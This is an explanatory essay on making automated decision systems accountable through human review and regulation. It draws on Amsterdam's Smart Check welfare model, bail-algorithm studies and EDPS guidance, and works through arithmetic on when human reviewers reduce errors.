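# Human agency and regulation as ways to make automated decisions responsible

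## The gap between a decision system and the people it affects

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual people. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to screen CVs, courts to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and welfare offices to sort claims. Sometimes the output takes effect at once, but more often it goes to a judge, caseworker or recruiter, who should weigh it before acting.

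Two mechanisms are often proposed for keeping automated decision systems in line with the values of the society around them. One is human agency, the power of people to shape, check or contest a system's decisions. The other is regulation, binding rules on the system or the organisation behind it, with someone to enforce them. The case for either starts from the gap between what a system's builders can measure and what happens to the people it affects. Builders can measure how well the system's outputs match their records, but a good match guarantees very little about whether it is right for someone to be refused, visited at home or jailed for a night.

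### From data to consequence

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and shelved it in 2023. The model was meant to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. It is a good example because the city opened it to outsiders. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the code and test results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a fuller account, which Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

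City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Because the labels record what officials concluded, if caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often than others, the model could reproduce their mistake as though it were a fact about the group.

A model can have good accuracy figures even when it is trained to predict the wrong outcome. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. It appeared well calibrated on costs for both Black and White patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. A subtler version of the problem arises in child welfare. A screening office needs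 to estimate the risk to a child if it does not intervene, but its records show what happened after it had decided whether to intervene. A model trained naively on those records estimates the outcome expected under the office's past decisions. Families whom the intervention helped therefore look low-risk, and the model tends to screen out cases that would benefit from help.

Analysts now leave some of these choices to language models, which makes it easier to overlook the effect of past decisions. When Zhang and Coston asked such models to write the prediction code without hinting at the problem, the five newest corrected for this effect in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare ones. Prompts that spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure raised the rate to 99–100%, so the models could make the correction if someone had already recognized the need for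 it.

Choosing inputs also involves judgement. Smart Check used 15, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. Information that a form cannot record can matter as much as the inputs chosen. Eligibility for the German care allowance depends on a form that rates independence in daily activities on a four-point scale. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), a paper on auditing how decision systems describe people, criticises the form's poor fit with conditions that come and go. For example, no rating accurately describes someone who can wash unaided on Monday but not on Thursday.

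From its inputs Smart Check computed a risk score, and any application above 0.56 went to an investigator. The number looks technical, but a cut-off has to settle how many wrongful investigations are worth one caught error. Suppose p is the probability that an application contains a serious error, W is the harm of investigating someone who did nothing wrong, and M is the harm of missing a real error. Investigating makes sense when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × W, which is the same as saying:

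p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful investigation and a missed case are equally harmful, the cut-off for investigating someone is a probability of one half. If a wrongful investigation is three times as bad, the cut-off rises to three quarters. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) studies this class of decision, which also covers lending, fraud detection and pretrial release. It criticises the common practice of applying one conventional cut-off to everybody, although the harms differ from person to person. It also shows that a cut-off that suits accurate probabilities can be wrong for inaccurate ones. Smart Check's scores were probably inaccurate as probabilities, because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports concluded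 that the pilot's cut-off was too low.

*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes an algorithm that "only advises" and leaves decisions to employees. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third employee, from income support, took the final decision. But the investigation itself could have consequences for applicants, even those who later received the benefit in full. Officials could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced, and payments could stall in the meantime.

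The city also had to decide what treating groups equally would mean. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common fairness measures for the original model, and which group was treated worse depended on the measure.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
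| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That choice is defensible, though officials could have defended another. They could not have equalized all four measures, because when the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, closing the gap on one measure opens a gap on another.

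### Passing the test and failing anyway

In the city's first trial, on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Data scientists then reweighted the training data. By the city's chosen measure, the difference almost disappeared, and Smart Check met its fairness target.

In the 2023 live pilot, the team ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It flagged more people than the old process had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and according to the Pulitzer Center article it was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that warranted scrutiny. The bias had also returned in reverse, now against Dutch nationals and women. The city stopped the project that November. Some of this was an ordinary engineering fault, since a higher threshold would have reduced the number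 of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to discontinue the experiment. Its members argued that running every applicant through the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better engineering, such as reweighting the data, would not have resolved this objection because it was not about the algorithm's error rate.

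*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of why systems that succeed technically can so easily fail socially. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness and justice are properties of whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so looking for them inside the box is a category error. They argue for studying the sociotechnical system, the combination of technical and social components that must work together for the technology to work. The idea goes back to studies of labour in English coal mines after the Second World War. The paper describes five "abstraction traps" that people can fall into when they forget to consider the whole system.

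Selbst and colleagues' main example is the pretrial risk score, which estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. A developer may promise that with certain thresholds the tool's racial disparity stays below some limit. But the promise covers only the tool's recommendations, and judges make the decisions. In a hypothetical case, the tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation for one group but release 10 of the 30 in the other, the courts detain 30% of one group and 20% of the other, even though the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, a failure to model the entire system over which fairness was supposed to hold.

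A score can also change how the people around it behave, a problem known as the ripple effect trap. A judge may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. Defendants have a reason to lie on a questionnaire about how many of their friends have been arrested. An institution's purposes can shift as well. Because a risk score quantifies dangerousness, judges may give less weight at sentencing to aims that nobody has quantified, such as rehabilitation.

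People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool from one social setting to another, say from hiring to bail, and assume the task is the same because the mathematics is. Even two court districts may differ too much in their fairness concerns for a transfer to work. In the formalism trap, developers treat a formula as the full meaning of a social concept. Selbst and colleagues point out that fairness is partly procedural: an employer who fires someone for their race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, though the outcome is identical. Fairness also depends on context and is open to political dispute. For example, developers can calculate how Amsterdam's four measures conflict, but they cannot calculate which one should take priority.

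The last trap, solutionism, is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Amsterdam spent an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a conversation about whether the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person. Selbst and colleagues want designers to ask whether technology is the best answer before they build anything, and to frame the model last. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, arguing that decision-making built on optimising predictive accuracy is illegitimate by default, unless the developer can justify how a given system avoids a recurring set of flaws.

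The city's own tests showed that caseworkers were biased too, against Dutch nationals and women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, raised a serious objection to dropping the model, which was that the city would go back to a process with known faults. He has a point, because failure in the social setting is an argument against a system only in comparison with whatever would replace it. Selbst and colleagues themselves ask for that comparison. The traps they describe are reasons why the builder's own test cannot settle whether to use a system, but they are not evidence that human decisions are better.

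### Two mechanisms, and two kinds of agency

If the trouble arises where the technical system meets the social one, a remedy has to work there. *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems* (Chu, 2021) proposes human agency and regulation as the main interventions, supported by a decentralised computing infrastructure. For commercial services, Chu defines human agency as "the empowerment of users in making self-interested decisions". In public policy, he adds, people whose lives a system affects need a say in its construction and recourse against its decisions. He defines regulation as any rule or norm, whether "algorithmic, administrative, legal, or cultural", that constrains the technical system or the organisations around it.

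That definition is very wide, covering statutes, professional customs and a line of code that blocks a forbidden output. The breadth suits Chu's purpose of designing software that could handle many kinds of rule, but it makes the effect of regulation almost impossible to assess, since nearly any restraint would count. From here on, "regulation" has the narrower legal meaning of binding rules with an enforcer. This excludes a company's voluntary code of ethics, though a law could turn it into regulation.

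An earlier list shows how much the vocabulary varies. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) asks who should decide when an autonomous machine faces a moral dilemma, and she gives designers four options. Under human control, a person takes responsibility for the decision, in arrangements that range from supervising an autopilot to having the machine watch over the human. Under regulation, engineers constrain the environment so tightly that the dilemma never arises, as on a smart highway where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. The other two are an artificial moral agent, which reasons about right and wrong itself, and a random choice.

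Dignum uses "regulation" to mean something closer to a designed constraint, like a guard rail, than to legislation, so her list does not assess law. She and Chu disagree about how human control and regulation relate. Dignum presents them as alternative designs: if the constraint is built well enough, nobody has to decide in the moment. Chu thinks each needs the other, because good rules come from institutions, and institutions work only if the people in them have agency.

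Dignum and Chu also have different people in mind. Dignum's human controller operates or supervises the machine. Chu's agents are a system's users and the people it makes decisions about, and his definition leaves out the official who checks the output. Both groups exercise human agency, but they need separate treatment. A reviewer carries out human review, which is a judgement on an individual output before or after it takes effect. An affected person is someone the system makes a decision about.

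Reviewers usually have the case file and the authority to depart from the system's output, but they work for the organisation, and other people bear most of the harm from their mistakes. The people affected bear that harm and know things about their own lives that the file lacks, but they often cannot see how the system produced a score. Amsterdam gave its reviewers training and written instructions against automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough independent checking. On the side of the people affected, the Participation Council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but it could not stop the pilot.

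### An example with round numbers

A hypothetical benefits office, with illustrative figures, makes it easier to compare what each mechanism can reach. The office uses an automated system to decide 10,000 applications a year. The system gets 1,000 of them wrong: 600 are wrongful refusals, in which an eligible person gets nothing, and 400 are wrongful approvals.

| Outcome | Applications a year (illustrative) |
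|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 9,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 600 |
| Wrongful approvals | 400 |

The office could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy whether it wrongly refused 600 people and wrongly approved 400, or wrongly refused 400 and wrongly approved 600. In the second case, 200 fewer eligible people would go without money.

Only the 600 have a reason to complain, so appeals by affected persons can correct at most 600 of the 1,000 errors, even if everyone appeals and wins. Reviewers could in principle catch any of the 1,000, but they would have to find them among 10,000 files with nothing to mark the wrong ones. A rule requiring the office to test and repair the system before using it could reduce the number of errors, but by itself it would not help an applicant affected by one that remains.

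## How human review of automated decisions works

A reviewer's skill affects how many of the benefits office's 1,000 wrong decisions they find, but so do where the office places them in the process and how good the system already is.

### Where the reviewer stands

The human reviewer's most familiar role is to approve a system's recommendation before anything is done about it. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". In Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, an employee checked each flag before a colleague began an investigation.

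A monitor works "on the loop", meaning that decisions take effect unless the monitor steps in. This lets one person cover far more decisions. But the monitor has to notice that something is wrong before having any reason to open the file, and may have only seconds to react.

A manager can also set the system's goals and cut-offs and check its totals without reviewing individual cases. This is not human review in the strict sense, because the manager does not judge any single output. But totals can reveal things that a single case file does not, such as whether the system refuses 10% or 40% of applicants from a district.

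*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation usually needs several of these positions at once. It uses the wider term "human oversight" and divides it into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or stop single outputs. People in the systemic layer watch performance over many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. One person may work in more than one layer, as when a radiologist overrides a scan result and also reports a series of similar mistakes.

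An office can also send reviewers only the doubtful cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The decision goes ahead automatically if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For a benefits claim, the set might contain "approve", "refuse" or both, and a caseworker would see only the claims with both.

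Any such filter will fail to send a person the mistakes that the system makes confidently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. Many systems cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty may proceed if nobody has built a way to refer the case.

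### One review from start to finish

Gaube and colleagues break review into four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. One of their worked examples is a hiring system in which applicants record video answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound is known to make the transcripts less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and transcription errors can lower the score.

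Suppose a hiring manager opens the file of an applicant who scored 35. While monitoring, the manager sees a warning that the transcript probably contains many errors. The manager then assesses the risk that the low score reflects a poor microphone rather than the applicant's answers. If the microphone seems to be the cause, the manager decides to disregard the score and intervenes by watching the video and rating the applicant independently.

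The manager also reports the problem. A technician can then check whether scores have shifted for particular groups of applicants, and a compliance officer can judge whether the pattern is a fairness issue. Either can stop the scoring module. When Gaube and colleagues described this process, they noticed that two people formally held oversight duties and that each might leave the job to the other.

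They treat monitoring as signal detection, the standard psychological model of how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The reviewer looks for cues that an output is wrong, and can fail because the cue is not on the screen or because they overlook or misread it. In the hiring example, even a diligent manager has almost no chance of spotting the fault without the transcript warning.

Under the same model, telling reviewers to be more suspicious is a poor remedy. Suspicious reviewers act on weaker cues, so they catch more wrong outputs but also reverse more correct ones. To improve on both counts, reviewers need better cues or more skill at reading them.

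### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do it. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it. They also need self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which someone exhausted or bored into inattention lacks. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means they want to reduce the risk.

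On this account, a reviewer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. This is a definition, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because someone minding a factory robot needs a stop button, while someone checking university admissions may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation. The definition is most useful for working out why a particular review arrangement failed.

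In Poland's public employment service, human reviewers lacked real power to change automated decisions. Between 2014 and 2019 the service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, therefore includes questions on whether the job description states the power to override and whether operators can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

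Besides the case file, the reviewer needs to know which factors the system used, how much confidence it assigned to its output and where it tends to fail. Explanations can help, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cautions that they usually describe how the system normally works and may not show that a particular case is an exception. A clear explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing.

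Reviewers also need time to use the information. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or learning where the AI tended to award undeserved marks. The workshops were small and recorded how people experienced the task, so they don't establish which approach catches the most errors. To limit time pressure, the EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift.

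Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the four conditions because they see it as a means to meeting them. A competent reviewer is more likely to know what is wrong and use their power well. They suggest hiring subject experts and training them on real system errors. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers increasingly need some technical knowledge of how AI models behave and fail. An experienced caseworker may know benefits law thoroughly but not know that a missing database field produces a refusal.

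Even a capable reviewer with plenty of time may have little incentive to review decisions carefully. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review. The EDPS uses the case to show that giving reviewers the power to override decisions does little good when management wants cases processed quickly.

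Reviewers' motives can go wrong in less obvious ways. The hiring manager in the earlier example has to fill the post quickly with the best candidate and also prevent unfairness, and these duties may conflict. Sterz and colleagues point out that if every override requires a written justification, a reviewer who lacks a ready explanation may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the report, even though the requirement seems to promote accountability. Conversely, bored reviewers may override outputs to feel needed.

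### When review reduces errors

Meeting these conditions makes good review possible, but whether it leaves fewer errors is a matter of arithmetic. Let h be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. If someone reviews every application in the benefits office, the year ends with:

errors after review = 1,000 × (1 − h) + 9,000 × f

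The part with h counts the system's mistakes that the reviewer missed, and the part with f counts the mistakes that the reviewer added.

If an automated system produces 10,000 outputs and 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ones leaves 600 errors. If the same reviewer reverses 5% of the right outputs, that adds 450 errors, and the total of 1,050 is worse than having no reviewer. Reversing only 2% of the right outputs adds 180 errors, for a total of 780. This difference of three percentage points decides whether review helps, because there are nine times as many right outputs to spoil as wrong ones to fix.

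Review therefore reduces errors only if 1,000h is greater than 9,000f, so h/f must exceed 9. For a system with error rate e, the condition is:

h / f > (1 − e) / e

Reviewers must meet a higher standard as the system improves. The table below keeps the better reviewer, with h at 40% and f at 2%, and changes only the system.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | h/f must exceed | Errors after review |
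|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 4 | 1,360 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 19 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 258 |

This reviewer's ratio of 20 is ample at an error rate of 10% and barely enough at 5%. At 1%, the reviewer more than doubles the number of errors. The EDPS checklist rules out using reviewers as a long-term plan for bad systems. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harmful results is unfit for deployment and should stay out of production until someone has dealt with the risks. The accuracy argument for reviewing every output is therefore strongest for systems that an organisation should repair first.

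In simpler terms, review reduces errors when more than half of all overrides are right. The reviewer makes 850 overrides when f is 5% and 580 when f is 2%, but 400 are right in both cases. The number of overrides alone is therefore a poor measure of review, since the more active reviewer in this example makes more wrong overrides. An office can estimate the share that are right by asking a second person to re-examine a sample. Measuring h is harder because it means finding errors that the reviewer missed. The checklist recommends recording and analysing every override and also sampling the decision logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

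Reviewing fewer cases can give better results. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 outputs are refusals, 600 of them wrong, and the other 7,000 are approvals, 400 of them wrong. Review reduces errors among the refusals if h/f exceeds 4, but among the approvals only if it exceeds 16.5. The weaker reviewer, who corrects 40% of wrong decisions (h) and overturns 5% of correct ones (f), would raise the total from 1,000 errors to 1,050 by reviewing everything, but lower it to 880 by reviewing only refusals. With the same total time, they would also have more than three times as long for each file.

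These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the threshold for reviewing refusals falls from 4 to about 1.3, and even a fairly inaccurate reviewer does more good than harm. The formula also applies only to decisions with two possible outcomes, where reversing a wrong decision always makes it right. A caseworker who changes the amount of a payment can replace one wrong figure with another.

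An office has to measure the system and its reviewers together, on its own cases. It is unsafe to combine e from the provider's tests with h and f from a study of reviewers elsewhere. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that two claims can each have good support without supporting a conclusion drawn from both. The provider may have tested different cases from those the office handles, and the reviewers in the study may have faced easier mistakes or had more time.

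### How reviewers go wrong

Another reason to measure h and f together is that they can change in response to the system. The clearest example is automation bias, in which reviewers who have seen hundreds of sound recommendations begin to rely on the recommendation instead of examining the case. Sterz and colleagues note that this is partly rational, because attention is scarce and a reliable system seems to need less of it. When nothing bad follows, inattention can become a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness. A better system may therefore lower h just when, by the arithmetic, the reviewer needs to perform better.

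The output can also distort the judgement of a reviewer who does examine the case. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the file tends to notice the evidence that fits it, an effect known as anchoring. One remedy is to show the score only after the judge has reached a provisional view. Making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the effect somewhat, though it also makes them like the system less.

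A reviewer who approves every decision has h and f both at zero, so the benefits office is left with the same 1,000 errors and no new ones. The office still pays the reviewer's salary, and managers and applicants may wrongly believe that somebody has checked the decisions.

Selective adherence, which can be worse, means that a reviewer follows the output when it matches what they already believe about a person or group and resists it when it doesn't. The judges in the earlier pretrial example, who detained every defendant recommended for detention in one group but released a third of those in the other, would fit this description if prejudice explained the difference. An office that measured only average h and f could miss selective adherence, because its reviewers might be correcting wrongful refusals only for applicants they find sympathetic.

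Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Caseworkers who decided claims from scratch learned to recognize unusual ones, but those who only approve recommendations get less practice and may never find out whether they were right. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using the system can erode the expertise needed to supervise it. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related irony, that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The EDPS checklist suggests periodically testing reviewers without the system's help and rotating them between tasks.

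People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and even a highly skilled person's vigilance can fail within a single shift. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver supervising it was watching a television show on her phone. Someone reviewing a long run of correct benefit decisions has the same problem, though it is less visible.

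One countermeasure in the checklist is to plant simulated errors among the real cases, so long as this harms no applicant, and record how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. Reviewers then encounter errors more often. The office can also estimate h, because it knows how many errors it planted, but the estimate is only as good as the planted errors are realistic.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

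Many people would object if an office stopped reviewing the decisions of a very good automated system, even if its ordinary reviewers did not make those decisions more accurate. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, traces many such objections to an idea he calls individual justice, which holds that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

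A statistical model cannot consider an applicant's case individually, because it reaches its score by generalising from past cases. Adding more variables only makes the comparison group smaller. An applicant may belong to a group in which 95% of refusals are correct and still be entitled to ask whether anyone considered her reasons.

Individual justice, the ideal of judging each case on its merits, is an argument for human review only if the reviewer examines the case itself, rather than glancing at a score and signing. Even then, officials generalise as automated systems do, from experience and sometimes from prejudice. Judging every case afresh also makes decisions less consistent, since two caseworkers may treat identical facts differently.

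A more practical reason is that people can find out things the system doesn't know. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare applicant whose hardship is undocumented, or whose income records conflict with what they declared. A caseworker can call the applicant and ask. *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) reports a similar requirement in the authority's guidance, that human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those beyond the algorithm's inputs. This is an argument about accuracy, judged against the applicant's life rather than the office's records. It fails if the reviewer has only the data the system had and no time to call.

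Of the reasons for human review, dignity is the hardest to measure. Some people feel that a decision about their income or liberty should come from someone who could have listened to them and decided otherwise, and that even a correct score reduces them to a percentage. This feeling deserves weight, but human involvement does not guarantee respectful treatment. In Amsterdam, for example, human officials visited welfare applicants' homes, sometimes unannounced.

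In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examines whether such reasons justify a legal right to a human decision. He observes that European law has embraced the idea and American law is moving towards it, but no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. He considers several possible foundations, including accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the demand for individual treatment, and concludes that none justifies a general right. He tentatively suggests that the available evidence points instead towards a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

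Huq and Binns disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone can accept that individual justice requires human judgement and still doubt that everyone should have a right to it for every parking fine. Huq's objection to such a right is strongest where the facts are simple and the machine is demonstrably more accurate, and weakest where a decision depends on circumstances that nobody has recorded. His alternative also needs someone to set and enforce a standard for the machine, which makes it a form of regulation.

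### When the reviewer supervises an AI agent

The system described so far produces one output per person. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through other software. In the benefits office, it might look up an address, write to an employer, request a bank statement and suspend a payment before a caseworker opens the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes a model's output from the agent's decision and the action it then takes. For example, a mistake in a draft does not harm the applicant until the agent sends it.

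Requiring a person to approve every action soon becomes impractical. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions per application, or 200,000 a year, and each of the 1,000 wrong decisions results from one bad action. At a minute each, approvals would take more than 3,300 hours a year. Only 0.5% of actions would be bad, so h/f would have to exceed 199 for the reviewer to correct more actions than they spoil. That figure overstates the difficulty when blocking a good action only causes a delay, because the agent can often try again. The reviewer would still be looking for one bad action in 200, under conditions that wear down vigilance.

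Errors can also spread across actions that look reasonable one at a time. For example, the agent might copy an old address into a file, send a request for documents to that address, record that no reply came within 14 days and propose to stop the payment. A reviewer who sees only the last step will find a missed deadline and a correct application of the rule. They need to see the whole sequence, including where the address came from, to catch the mistake.

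Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails built in before deployment. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a related approach called action control, which limits the tools an agent may use and the actions it may take, and enforces those limits at the moment of action. The benefits office could let its agent read records and draft letters freely, but require a caseworker's approval before it refuses a claim, suspends a payment or demands private documents. The reviewer would then examine a few consequential actions per claim instead of 20. Most of the protection would depend on whoever drew up the list of permissions, and a harmful action wrongly classed as routine would go ahead without human review.

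## What studies of human review have found

Studies of reviewers at work have found very different results. In one American city, most bail judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. However, child protection teams that could consult a risk score made decisions that kept more children out of hospital.

### Fair and unfair advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether reviewers filter out discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. Professionals who received recommendations from a discriminatory system followed them as often as those who received recommendations from a fair one.

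The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In one, which represented work, they did as many sums as they could in five minutes. In the other, which represented borrowing, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Leaving them out reduced accuracy from over 91% to under 85%. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

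Each of the 1,411 professionals picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a generic model along with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Participants didn't defer to either kind of model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation.

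The advice still changed the results. It pushed choices only slightly in one direction, but over more than 5,700 choices this was enough to change which group was favoured. Professionals working alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it became a preference for men. The generic models also biased choices against Italians, and the fair models did not reduce nationality bias.

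The professionals had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences also influenced their choices, just as much with a system as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that biased people might treat fair grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but found no sign of this.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that organisations should stop relying on individual reviewers and build an integrated system that addresses both human and AI bias. The experiment tested individual reviewers but not an integrated system, so it supports the first part of this advice better than the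 second.

### Bail judges and their overrides

No real jobs were at stake in that experiment, but a judge who overrides a bail recommendation may jail someone who would have turned up for trial or release someone who commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm estimates each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

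Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge releases fewer risky defendants and so would tend to see less misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among those released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have committed misconduct, the judge's overrides led to two more cases.

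The judge kept some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But this city assigns defendants to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from what happened when other judges released similar people. The answer depends on that extrapolation, although several ways of doing it gave similar results.

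*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain between October 2016 and March 2020. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been had the algorithm released the same share. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the later journal version.

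The skilled judges would have been hard to identify in advance. Their demographics, politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with much the same recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

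Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. Skilled judges showed no such drop.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge. Most judges would decide more accurately if they followed the algorithm, but requiring all of them to follow it would stop the best judges from improving on it. The same problem may arise in hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who overrode recommendations often made worse hires.

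### When people and scores worked well together

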